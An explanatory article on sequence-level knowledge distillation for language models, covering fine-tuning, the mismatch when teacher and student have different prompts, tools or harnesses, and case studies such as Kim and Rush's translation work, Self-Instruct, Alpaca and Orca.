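# Sequence-level knowledge distillation in language models, and its limits when teacher and student have different prompts and tools

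## Teacher, student, prompt and tools

Sequence-level knowledge distillation trains one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run, and the aim is for it to retain most of the teacher's performance on some range of tasks. In 2023 researchers used the method to build two well-known instruction-following models, Alpaca and Orca. Developers now also use it for models that reason at length and for agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software.

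The method needs only the teacher's text, so it is easy to apply. But the teacher's input usually includes instructions and often documents, and the teacher sometimes has access to a database or a search engine. The student may have to work without these, or with different ones, and then its training text reflects information and abilities it does not have.

### Next-token prediction

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, called the context, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model with a toy vocabulary of four words is given "So long and thanks for". It gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it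 to the end of the context and runs the network again. If it picks "all", the probability that the next word is "the" is 0.77. The loop continues until the model produces a special token that marks the end of its response.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For "all the" that is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Writing c for the context and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the response y:

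P(y | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × P(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂) × …

The context c appears in every factor, so a sentence added at the top of a prompt can change the probability of a token hundreds of words later.

A model's output depends on its context, its weights (the numbers set by training) and random sampling. Prompting changes only the context. A model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt, but as Jurafsky and Martin point out, the effect is lost when the conversation ends, because the weights haven't changed. Training does change the weights, so its effects last from one conversation to the next.

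### Fine-tuning on example outputs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on examples of the output a developer wants. No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026) calls it the "workhorse" of post-training, the work that follows a model's first long training on web text. Each example pairs a context with a desired response. For every token of that response, the training program computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the desired next word is "your" and the model gives it a probability of 0.15, the loss is 2.74, using base-2 logarithms. At a probability of 0.6, the loss would be 0.74. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this over the whole dataset.

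While computing the loss for a token, the program always puts the correct preceding tokens in the context, even where the model would have written something else. Jurafsky and Martin give the standard name for this, teacher forcing. (The "teacher" in that phrase is the training text and has nothing to do with a second model.)

Training programs mask the prompt, so only the response counts towards the loss. As the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* explains, the model then learns to write responses rather than to predict users' questions. In a conversation with several turns, some developers count only the model's last message and others count all of its messages. The masked text still affects training, because the loss is calculated from the response's probability given that text. Fine-tuning therefore makes a response more likely *in the context that the training example contains*. The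 loss is calculated the same way even if the writer of the response had a different context.

### System prompts, tools and harnesses

Developers normally put a system prompt in the context before the user's message. It sets out the model's role and rules, and the user usually does not see it. System prompts can be thousands of tokens long, as Anthropic's is for its Claude models. Software joins the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into a single sequence of tokens, with special markers showing where each begins and ends. The model continues from the end of that sequence.

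A tool is a function that the model can call but that other software runs, such as a web search, a calculator or a database query. The developer lists the available tools in the context, with each tool's name, description and arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model writes a structured request, the developer's program carries it out and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues, perhaps with another request. The model generates the request by next-token prediction, as it does any other text, and the result becomes part of the context for the tokens that follow.

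Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a short run of this kind. The question is what, besides the Apple Remote, can control the program Apple designed the remote for. The model searches for the remote and gets a text that names the program, Front Row. A search for "Front Row" finds no page but returns similar titles, including "Front Row (software)". The model searches for that title, and the page gives the answer, the keyboard's function keys. The last search would make little sense to someone who had not read the previous result. The full record of such a run, including the model's outputs, tool calls and their results, is called a trajectory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists "transcript" and "trace" as other names for it.

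The software that runs this loop is the harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), it controls, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results come back and when the run may stop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. Usage is not settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the prompt, tool descriptions and formats, and "harness" only for the program that executes the loop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues that the two overlap in practice because the harness keeps rebuilding the prompt as it runs, and reports that researchers increasingly use "harness" for the whole layer around the model. This broad sense is more useful for distillation because any part of that layer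 can differ between teacher and student.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested the same models with and without a policy in their prompt. The benchmark has an agent handle simulated customer service for a retailer and an airline, with the company's policy as the system prompt. When the policy was removed, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks and from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks. The paper explains that the retail rules are close to common sense, so a model can often do the right thing without reading them, but it can't guess an airline's baggage allowance for each cabin and membership tier. GPT-3.5 lost only 1.2 points on the airline tasks, but it had scored just 10.8% with the policy and had probably made little use of it. Both models are long out of date, and their scores are no guide to what current models can do. The comparison is still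 useful because it changed only the prompt and kept each model's weights the same.

### What the training file records

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes distillation in four steps. The developer tunes a prompt for a large model until the results are good, collects the model's responses, keeps those that meet some standard, and fine-tunes a smaller model on them. (OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, but the method does not depend on it.) The tuned prompt helped to produce every response in the dataset, but the developer decides whether to include it in the training file.

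Each line of the file holds one example, with a list of messages and, where relevant, a list of tools. A system prompt is optional. OpenAI's sample has a user's question about the weather in San Francisco, a call to a weather function as the correct response, and a description of that function, but no system prompt. The samples in another OpenAI guide, *Fine-tuning best practices*, each have a system prompt that opens by describing a chatbot called Marv as factual but sarcastic.

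Developers may leave the prompt out to save money. In Yao and colleagues' retail tests, input text made up 95.9% of the cost of running the GPT-4o agent, mainly because the policy and tool descriptions were long. A student that behaved just as well without them would be much cheaper to run. A company can also omit text by accident, for instance when its logs keep the customer's messages and the replies but not the text the harness inserted between them.

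OpenAI advises developers to include the instructions that worked best before fine-tuning in every training example, and warns that a model may need more examples to reach good results without those instructions. It also tells developers to check that each example contains all the information the response needs. For example, if the training responses compliment users on traits that the conversation never mentioned, the model may learn to make things up. OpenAI's guide gives no measurements to support this advice.

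### A customer-service example

Suppose a retailer uses a large model to answer its customers, and a customer writes that the kettle she bought has stopped working and she wants a refund.

The teacher's system prompt contains the refund policy, which is the same for every customer. The retailer refunds the full price to the original method of payment within 30 days of delivery, and offers store credit after that. The harness also inserts this customer's order record, which lists one $40 kettle bought with a gift card. The teacher can call an order-lookup tool that returns the current status of any order. It calls the tool and gets a delivery date of 12 days ago. The teacher replies that the kettle arrived 12 days ago, so the customer is entitled to a full refund, and that the $40 will go back to her gift card.

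The right to a refund comes from the policy, the amount and the gift card come from the record, and the 12 days come from the tool. None of this is in the customer's message. The retailer saves the customer's message and the final reply from this and thousands of other conversations, then fine-tunes a smaller model on the pairs. When it deploys this student, it gives it only the customer's message.

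Real test cases look much like this one. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a run on a task from *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, in which a customer returns a $989.70 tablet and wants the refund on a Mastercard. The order record shows that the customer paid with a gift card, and the policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's profile. An agent needs both the record and the policy to tell that the Mastercard is ruled out. The agent in that run had access to both but still agreed to the Mastercard refund at first, and a separate check on its proposed action corrected it.

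In the kettle case, the policy and the order record are hidden text, meaning they were in the teacher's context but are missing from the student's. The order-lookup function is a missing tool, so the student cannot find out when the kettle arrived.

A different harness causes a subtler mismatch. Suppose the retailer now gives the student the policy, the record and a lookup tool, but runs the student in a different program from the teacher's. The tool has a new name, takes an email address instead of an order number, and returns its results in a different layout. The student has everything the teacher had, but in a form the teacher never used.

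The student can also end up in situations the teacher never encountered. Without the order record, it may ask the customer for her order number, and she may send the wrong one or complain that the shop should already have it. Because the teacher had the record from the start, the training file contains no example of how to continue such a conversation.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities measure such differences. Suppose the reply has reached "the $40 will go back to your" and can continue only with "gift card" or "credit card". The teacher, with the record in its context, gives these continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A student without the record might give each 0.5.

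The entropy of a distribution p, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures its uncertainty in bits. It is zero when one option has all the probability. The student's entropy here is 1 bit, the maximum for two options, and the teacher's is 0.47 bits.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)). It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. If the teacher (p) gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student (q) gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. Swapping the roles gives 0.74 bits, so the order matters.

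## The training objective

A natural aim for distillation is to minimize the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution and the student's. Researchers first did this with classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. Text is harder because a language model can write more responses than any computer could list.

### Soft targets

The label on a photograph of a BMW gives a network only the correct class. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean pointed out in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) that a trained classifier's output contains more information. The classifier may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still many times the probability of "carrot". These ratios reflect how the classifier generalizes. A smaller network can learn them if it trains on the probabilities, which Hinton and colleagues called soft targets, as well as on the labels.

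Write p(k | x) for the probability the teacher gives to label k on input x, and q(k | x) for the student's. The loss is the cross-entropy:

L = −Σₖ p(k | x) log q(k | x)

The cross-entropy loss, −Σ p log q, where p is the teacher's distribution and q is the student's, equals the teacher's entropy plus KL(p‖q). Training the student does not change the teacher's entropy, so lowering the loss lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. With an ordinary label, p is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for everything else, so the sum reduces to minus the log of the student's probability for the correct answer, as in supervised fine-tuning.

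Good classifiers are often so confident that the small probabilities barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore flattened the distributions with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 2, for example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. The teacher and student both use the high temperature during training, and the student goes back to a temperature of 1 afterwards.

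On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a large teacher network made 67 test errors, and a smaller student network trained without the teacher made 146. When the student also had to match the teacher's soft targets, it made 74. In another run, the student's training images included no 3s. It still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after its bias against that label was corrected. Its only information about 3s was the probability the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

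### From tokens to whole responses

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, adapted the method to machine translation. Their models wrote a translation one word at a time, so each step was a classification over the vocabulary and the soft-target loss applied directly. With c for the context (here, the sentence to translate), y for the human translation in the training data, and v for any word in the vocabulary, the token-level loss is:

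L = −Σᵢ Σᵥ p(v | c, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) log q(v | c, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

At every position, the student learns to match the teacher's prediction for the next word, given the correct words so far. Kim and Rush call this word-level distillation, and they swap p and q relative to the notation here.

A translation is a whole sentence, though, and one wrong word can spoil the words after it. Kim and Rush wanted the student to match the teacher's distribution over complete translations. The loss has the same form, with each possible translation treated as if it were a label:

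L = −Σ_y p(y | c) log q(y | c)

This sum is far too long to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the size they used for English and German, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten words. They therefore replaced the teacher's distribution with one that puts all its probability on the single most likely translation, ŷ. Every other term disappears:

L ≈ −log q(ŷ | c)

Finding the most likely translation exactly is also impractical, so they approximated it with beam search, which keeps a small number of partial translations, five in their case. At each step it extends all of them by one word and keeps the five most probable results. When the translations are complete, it returns the best one. Greedy decoding is the simplest version, with a beam of one. It takes the most likely word at each step and never revises an earlier choice.

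Because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the loss splits into a sum:

−log q(ŷ | c) = −Σᵢ log q(ŷᵢ | c, ŷ₁…ŷᵢ₋₁)

This is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, with the teacher's output in place of a human translation. The teacher's probabilities no longer appear in it.

### A teacher with two answers

This approximation discards information. For example, suppose a teacher answers a question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time.

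If the developer trains the student on the teacher's most likely answer, every example has the answer A. The loss is −log₂ q(A), where q(A) is the student's probability of answering A, and it keeps falling as q(A) approaches 1. With enough training, the student almost always answers A, even though the teacher sometimes answers B.

If the developer samples the teacher's answers instead, the student learns the proportions in that sample. Ten samples contain seven As on average, but five or nine would not be unusual. With one sample, there is a 30% chance that the student learns to answer B. With 1,000, the proportion of As will usually be within three percentage points of 70%.

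If the developer has the teacher's full probabilities, the loss is −0.7 log₂ q(A) − 0.3 log₂ q(B). It is lowest when q(A) is 0.7, where it equals the teacher's entropy of 0.88 bits. One training example is enough to define this loss because it contains both of the teacher's probabilities.

Training on the teacher's samples therefore targets the same student as training on its full probabilities, but with more noise. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for tokens. Averaged over the teacher's samples, ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights in the same direction as training on the teacher's full probabilities. Training on the teacher's most likely answer, as Kim and Rush did, targets a different student. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (Zhou, Gu and Neubig, 2019) describes this as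 distillation over whole sentences with the temperature lowered towards zero, whereas Hinton and colleagues had raised the temperature to bring out the small probabilities.

Which student is best depends on what A and B are. A student that always answers A is better than its teacher if A is correct and B is a mistake, but is always wrong if A is the mistake. If both are good translations of the same sentence, it only loses some variety. The choice matters less if the developer runs the student greedily, since a student that gives A a probability of 0.7 will then also answer A every time.

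### The translation experiments

Kim and Rush's main experiment used four million English-German sentence pairs. The teacher was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with four layers of 1,000 units and 221 million parameters. The larger of two students had two layers of 500 units and 84 million parameters. Kim and Rush scored translations with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely the wording matches a human translation.

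| Model | BLEU, greedy | BLEU, beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| Student, no distillation | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Student, token-level | 15.4 | 17.7 |
| Student, sequence-level | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| Student, sequence-level plus interpolation | 18.9 | 19.3 |

Kim and Rush's main reported gains over the undistilled student are 4.2 points with greedy decoding and 1.7 with beam search. Sequence-level distillation alone produced the full gain with greedy decoding, but only 1.4 points with beam search. To reach 1.7, they added a further round of training called sequence-level interpolation. For each sentence, they took the teacher's 35 best candidates from beam search and trained the student on the one closest to the human translation, so this step requires human translations as well as the teacher's.

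When both used greedy decoding, the distilled student scored 1.2 points higher than the teacher. The student had learned from text that the teacher produced with beam search, so it could produce similar text without the search. Dropping the search also accounted for most of the speed-up. On a graphics processor, the student with greedy decoding translated 1,051 words a second, against 102 for the teacher with beam search, and scored 0.6 points lower. The teacher with greedy decoding translated 426 words a second, so dropping the search made translation about four times faster, and the smaller network made it about 2.5 times faster again.

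Token-level distillation did less well here, but on a much smaller Thai–English dataset it scored 13.6 with beam search, compared with 13.4 for sequence-level distillation. Combining the two methods raised the score to 14.2.

### Why one output was enough

A single translation seems a poor substitute for the teacher's whole distribution. In Kim and Rush's measurements, the teacher's greedy translation accounted for 1.3% of the probability on average, and the five candidates from beam search together accounted for 2.8%. These figures do not support their argument that, because beam search works so well in translation, much of the teacher's probability must lie on one output.

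These figures are a less serious problem than they seem, because whole sentences always have small probabilities. If every word in a 25-word sentence had a probability of 84%, the sentence would have a probability of about 1.3%. Much of the remaining probability can go to translations that differ only slightly from that sentence.

Kim and Rush's other explanation is more convincing. A small network cannot represent all the ways the teacher might translate a sentence, and training on one translation lets it learn one of them well. After distillation, the student assigned 16.9% of its probability to its greedy translation, compared with 0.9% for the undistilled student. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The student's perplexity on human translations rose from 8.2 to 22.7, even though its own translations resembled them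 more closely than before.

The teacher's translations are also more consistent than people's. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017) notes that human translators render "Thank you" in German as either "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank", while a trained teacher will pick the same one every time, though its translations are lower in quality than the original data. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on a dataset in which every English sentence had a German, a French and a Spanish translation. Their measure of complexity, the average entropy of each word's translations, was 3.67 for the full dataset, 3.30 when one of the three languages was chosen at random for each sentence, and 2.64 with a teacher's translations. Their students generated all the words of a sentence at once and, without distillation, mixed the three languages within a sentence. Students that generate one word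 at a time can avoid this because they see their previous words, so they have less to gain from consistency.

Beam search also chose better text than random sampling would have. In the English-to-German test in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020), beam search scored 34.9 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with human translations, while single random samples scored 20.5. Beam search scored higher even though, for more than half of the sentences in that test, its translation did not appear once in 1,000 random samples.

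Higher probability does not always mean better text. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search to find a translation model's most likely output, and for more than half of their test sentences it was an empty string. Their model was a newer design than Kim and Rush's, but if the same held for the older one, exact search would have left much of the student's training data blank, so Kim and Rush's approximate search probably helped.

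Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, found the same trade-off between quality and variety in language models. They used a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the reference, trained a 360-million-parameter teacher on its text, and then trained 135-million-parameter students on the teacher's text. Lowering the teacher's sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 raised the average log-probability that the reference model gave to a student's text from −4.52 to −0.79, but lowered the average log-probability that the student gave to the reference model's text from −4.05 to −4.35. Students trained at the lower temperature therefore wrote more probable text but covered less of what the reference model might write. Cha and Cho tested only models trained from scratch on general text, not instruction-following.

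Students also pick up their teachers' faults. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, compared distilled students with models of the same size trained on the original human translations. The distilled students translated better on average but produced 31% more translations that got stuck repeating a phrase, although this figure varied a lot between language pairs. Briefly fine-tuning the teacher on high-quality examples before it generated the training data cut this repetition in the students by more than half.

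Developers of language models now usually sample from the teacher. Zhao and colleagues give DeepSeek-R1, a family of reasoning models, as one example. Discarding the weaker responses, as in OpenAI's recipe, partly replaces Kim and Rush's beam search, since the student still learns from text that is better than the teacher's average.

### What each method needs from the teacher

Fine-tuning on human demonstrations uses the same loss as sequence-level distillation and differs only in the source of the text. Kim and Rush's undistilled student learned this way. This method needs no teacher, but people have to write every response, while a teacher can respond to any prompt a developer sends.

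Token-level distillation needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The teacher and student must also divide text into the same tokens so that their probabilities can be compared. At each position, these probabilities give the student much more information than a single token does.

Zhao and colleagues show that the KL divergence between two distributions over whole responses equals the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over responses that the teacher wrote. A developer with full access to the teacher can therefore compute the token-level loss on the teacher's own responses and get an unbiased estimate of the sequence-level objective, with less noise than from the sampled tokens alone. Kim and Rush's token-level loss was a different objective because the preceding words came from human translations.

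In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the targets, so the student trains on the kind of text it will have to continue when deployed. The usual version needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's text. Some forms need only the probability of the token the student chose, while others need the whole distribution (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*). The student also has to keep writing new text as it trains, whereas sequence-level distillation can use one fixed set of responses throughout.

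| Method | Who writes the text | What the teacher supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | People | Nothing |
| Sequence-level distillation | Teacher | Text |
| Token-level distillation | People or teacher | Probabilities for every possible next token |
| On-policy distillation (usual form) | Student | Probabilities for tokens in the student's text |

Many of the strongest models are closed, so outsiders can send them prompts but cannot download their weights. Such a model may return only text. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message that can appear when requesting probabilities: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Without probabilities, a developer cannot use token-level distillation or the usual form of on-policy distillation, but can still fine-tune the student on the teacher's responses.

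Some methods get around the restriction, but they start from the same text. *Knowledge Distillation of Black-Box Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained an open model to imitate GPT-4's responses, then used the open model's probabilities to teach a smaller student. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to tell the teacher's responses from the student's, and rewarded the student for responses that this network scored highly. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and GPT-4o as the judge, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1 under this method and 50.6 under sequence-level distillation. But the method begins with a round of ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text, and skipping that round lowered a smaller student's score from 50.8 to 49.7. Sequence-level distillation is therefore the simplest option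 for a closed teacher and the usual first step in more elaborate methods.

### Separate contexts for teacher and student

Kim and Rush's teacher and student translated the same sentence, so one symbol was enough for the context. With a prompted teacher there may be two contexts. Write c_T for everything the teacher has in its context apart from its own response, and c_S for the same thing in the student's training example. The sequence-level loss becomes:

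L = −Σ_y p(y | c_T) log q(y | c_S)

As before, it equals the teacher's entropy plus a KL divergence, now between p(· | c_T) and q(· | c_S). Song and Zheng's survey uses a similar general formula, in which the teacher's view can include information that the student lacks. When the teacher writes a single response ŷ, the loss for that response is:

L = −Σᵢ log q(ŷᵢ | c_S, ŷ₁…ŷᵢ₋₁)

The teacher's context does not appear in this formula, so it affects training only through ŷ. In the kettle example, c_T contains the refund policy, the order record and the result of the lookup, while c_S contains only the customer's message. Training raises the probability of "$40" and "gift card" given only that message. Another customer could send the same message about a $60 kettle bought with a credit card, and no student could match the teacher's replies to both customers from c_S alone.

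For an agent, both contexts also include the tool descriptions and any tool results so far, so they can differ at every step of a trajectory. Even when the contexts are identical, the preceding tokens ŷ₁…ŷᵢ₋₁ come from the teacher during training and from the student at inference.

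## Instruction tuning with Alpaca and Orca

A model trained only on web text often handles requests badly. It may write more text like the request instead of answering, or answer and then keep writing. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on a wide variety of tasks, each stated in ordinary language. It teaches a model to carry out a request and then stop.

People wrote the first instruction datasets, which was slow and expensive, and they tended to write tasks like those researchers already used as tests. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had a language model write both the tasks and the answers. A Stanford group then used this method to train Alpaca on a stronger model's output, and Orca's developers changed the kind of answer they requested from the teacher.

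### The Self-Instruct recipe

Wang and colleagues began with 175 seed tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with an instruction and one worked example. They used these tasks to prompt GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

Self-Instruct generated new instructions by showing GPT-3 a list of eight existing ones and having it continue the list. Six came from the seed tasks and two from GPT-3's earlier output, to make the results more varied. Self-Instruct added the new instructions to the pool and repeated the process until it had 52,445.

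GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each instruction, with worked examples from other tasks in its prompt. Some tasks, such as writing an essay on a given subject, need no separate input. Writing the input first worked badly for classification tasks. When the task was to spot grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote a sentence with no errors, so almost every example would have had the same answer. For these tasks, Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 list the possible answers first and then write an input to fit each one.

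The next step was to filter the new instructions. An instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. "Write an essay about school safety" and "Write an essay about road safety" share five of their six words and score 0.83, so the filter would drop the second. Other rules removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, which GPT-3 could not process. They also removed answers that only repeated the input, and examples that had the same input but different answers.

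Finally, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the remaining 82,439 examples, computing the loss only on the answers. They varied the prompt format, for instance by sometimes putting "Task:" before the instruction, so that the model would not depend on one format. The training prompts left out the worked examples that GPT-3 had seen when it wrote the answers, so the contexts for generation and training already differed. However, those worked examples came from other tasks and mainly showed GPT-3 what an answer should look like, which the fine-tuned model could learn without them.

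### What GPT-3 gained from its own answers

None of the filtering rules checked whether an answer was correct. One of the paper's authors reviewed 200 examples by hand and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. At least one part was faulty in 46% of the examples.

Fine-tuning on this data still helped a great deal. On 119 language tasks not used in its training, the model's ROUGE-L score against the reference answers, now on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 6.8 to 39.9. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that the faulty examples were useful because most were in the right format or partly correct.

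Much of that 33-point gain probably came from learning to answer at all. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not know when to stop. Its score of 6.8 is a poor measure of what it knew, since an untuned model with 11 billion parameters scored 25.7 on the same tasks and GPT-3 has 175 billion.

Wang and colleagues also wrote 252 new instructions that ordinary users might give, such as requests for help with emails or social media posts, and graded the models' responses themselves. The fine-tuned GPT-3 gave acceptable responses almost as often as InstructGPT, with a gap of 5%. They repeated the training with smaller samples of the data and found that most of the improvement came from the first 16,000 instructions.

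Improving the answers helped more than adding tasks. In one test, Wang and colleagues kept all the instructions and inputs but had text-davinci-003, a newer and much stronger OpenAI model, rewrite the answers. GPT-3 did 10% better after training on these than on its own answers. The original experiment had used GPT-3 as both teacher and student, while this test was sequence-level distillation from a stronger teacher, which Alpaca's developers also used.

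### Alpaca

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues built *Alpaca* because they wanted an instruction-following model that university researchers could study, and the best ones were closed. As their student, they chose the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a family of models that Meta had trained on general text and just released.

They started from Wang and colleagues' 175 seed tasks and simplified the generation process. text-davinci-003 wrote 52,000 new instructions and an answer to each, at a cost of less than $500, or about one cent per example. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100. (These figures leave out the far larger cost of training LLaMA and text-davinci-003, which Meta and OpenAI had already paid.)

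In a blind comparison, five of Alpaca's authors judged its responses against text-davinci-003's on the everyday instructions from the Self-Instruct paper. They preferred Alpaca's response 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. Taori and colleagues wrote that the result surprised them, given how small the model and the dataset were.

A tie in 179 comparisons doesn't rule out a modest advantage for one model, because chance alone could shift Alpaca's share by about seven percentage points in either direction. The instructions were also short, single requests, and the judges were the people who had built the model. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the evaluation was limited in scale and variety. Such limited evaluation was normal at the time. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recalls that the benchmark for Alpaca and similar models was "fully vibes (and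 human evaluation)".

Taori and colleagues also reported that Alpaca often made up facts, even compared with text-davinci-003. In one example it gave Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma had replaced decades earlier. Its answers were usually shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003's were short, so it had learned its teacher's style as well as how to follow instructions. Later researchers tested directly whether it had also learned the teacher's other abilities. The Alpaca team later took the public demo offline, citing hosting costs and weaknesses in the content filter.

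### Orca and explanation data

An answer can be correct without showing how to reach it. Suppose the question in a training example is when a train will arrive if it leaves at 2:40 and takes 95 minutes. If the teacher answers only "4:15", the student has to learn to produce the result in one step. The teacher might instead write that 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, that an hour after 2:40 is 3:40, and that 35 minutes after that is 4:15. Each step is easier to predict from the text before it than the final answer is from the question alone. After training, the student can write out similar steps to reach its answer.

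Orca's developers asked the teacher for explanations like this by adding a system message, another name for a system prompt, to the usual pair of request and response, according to *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024). These messages included "explain like I'm five, think step-by-step" and an instruction to give a long and detailed answer. The teachers were ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the student was a LLaMA model trained on their explanations with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

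Alpaca's teacher wrote the tasks as well as the responses. Orca's developers took their tasks from FLAN-v2, a large public collection of language tasks with instructions, and needed the teacher only for the responses. A ready-made collection has the advantage that people have already checked that the tasks make sense, but Xu and colleagues point out that its instructions come from templates and may not resemble what users would type.

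Orca 2, the successor to Orca, used GPT-4 as its teacher and added mathematics and other synthetic tasks to the FLAN-v2 data. Its developers also trained the student to choose the best strategy for each task, using the first Orca's performance as a guide. Working through a problem step by step makes a response longer and takes more compute, and a simple factual question may not need it. In some cases a developer can remove the teacher's instructions before training, so that the student has to choose a strategy without them.

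Xu and colleagues conclude that this approach greatly improved small models' ability to follow instructions that require reasoning. *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (2026) also credits the Orca work with substantial gains, which it attributes to presenting knowledge at a level that suits the student. But Orca and Alpaca also had different teachers and tasks, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of Orca's explanations. Xu and colleagues write that a more capable student needs a stronger teacher and more varied data, and they cite Orca's data as an example of this variety.

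### Why the recipe spread

Alpaca showed that a small team could build an instruction-following model in a few hours for less than $600. The team needed no special access to the teacher, text-davinci-003, because anyone could buy its output from OpenAI. The team trained the model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, for which free software already existed. It also published its data, so other researchers could skip the generation step or improve on it.

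Human-written data would have cost far more. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human judgment about which of two responses is better costs $1 or more, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. Writing a good response usually takes a person longer than comparing two.

Developers soon changed parts of the recipe. *Survey on Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes how Peng and colleagues used GPT-4 as the teacher for 52,000 examples in English and Chinese. Others changed the tasks, because a model that writes tasks from a few seed examples tends to produce similar ones and may amplify any bias in those seeds. WizardLM's developers had ChatGPT rewrite Alpaca's instructions over four rounds to make them harder and more varied, which produced 250,000 examples. Vicuna's developers used ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT. These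 contained real requests, often with several turns.

| Model | Source of the tasks | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 175 seed tasks, expanded by the teacher | GPT-3 | GPT-3 |
| Alpaca | The same 175 seed tasks, expanded by the teacher | text-davinci-003 | LLaMA |
| WizardLM | Alpaca's instructions, made harder by the teacher | ChatGPT | LLaMA |
| Vicuna | Users' conversations | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | LLaMA |
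| Orca | FLAN-v2 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | LLaMA |
| Orca 2 | FLAN-v2, mathematics and other synthetic tasks | GPT-4 | LLaMA |

The training of phi-1, a small coding model, departed further from the original method. GPT-3.5 wrote a billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions for it, using prompts that included random topics or function names to make the text more varied. According to Xu and colleagues, phi-1 beat nearly all open models on two standard coding tests, although it was a tenth of their size and had trained on a hundredth as much data. Those tests covered short programming problems much like the exercises, so the results do not show that the same approach would work as well for broader abilities.

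### The recipe in 2026

Lambert writes that synthetic data has "largely won" over human-written data in supervised fine-tuning, because strong models write better responses than most people can at the scale needed. The main exceptions are some of the hardest reasoning problems. He dates the change to GPT-4 and models of similar ability, and considers earlier models too unreliable to generate or check training data. These include GPT-3.5-Turbo, a close relative of Alpaca's teacher.

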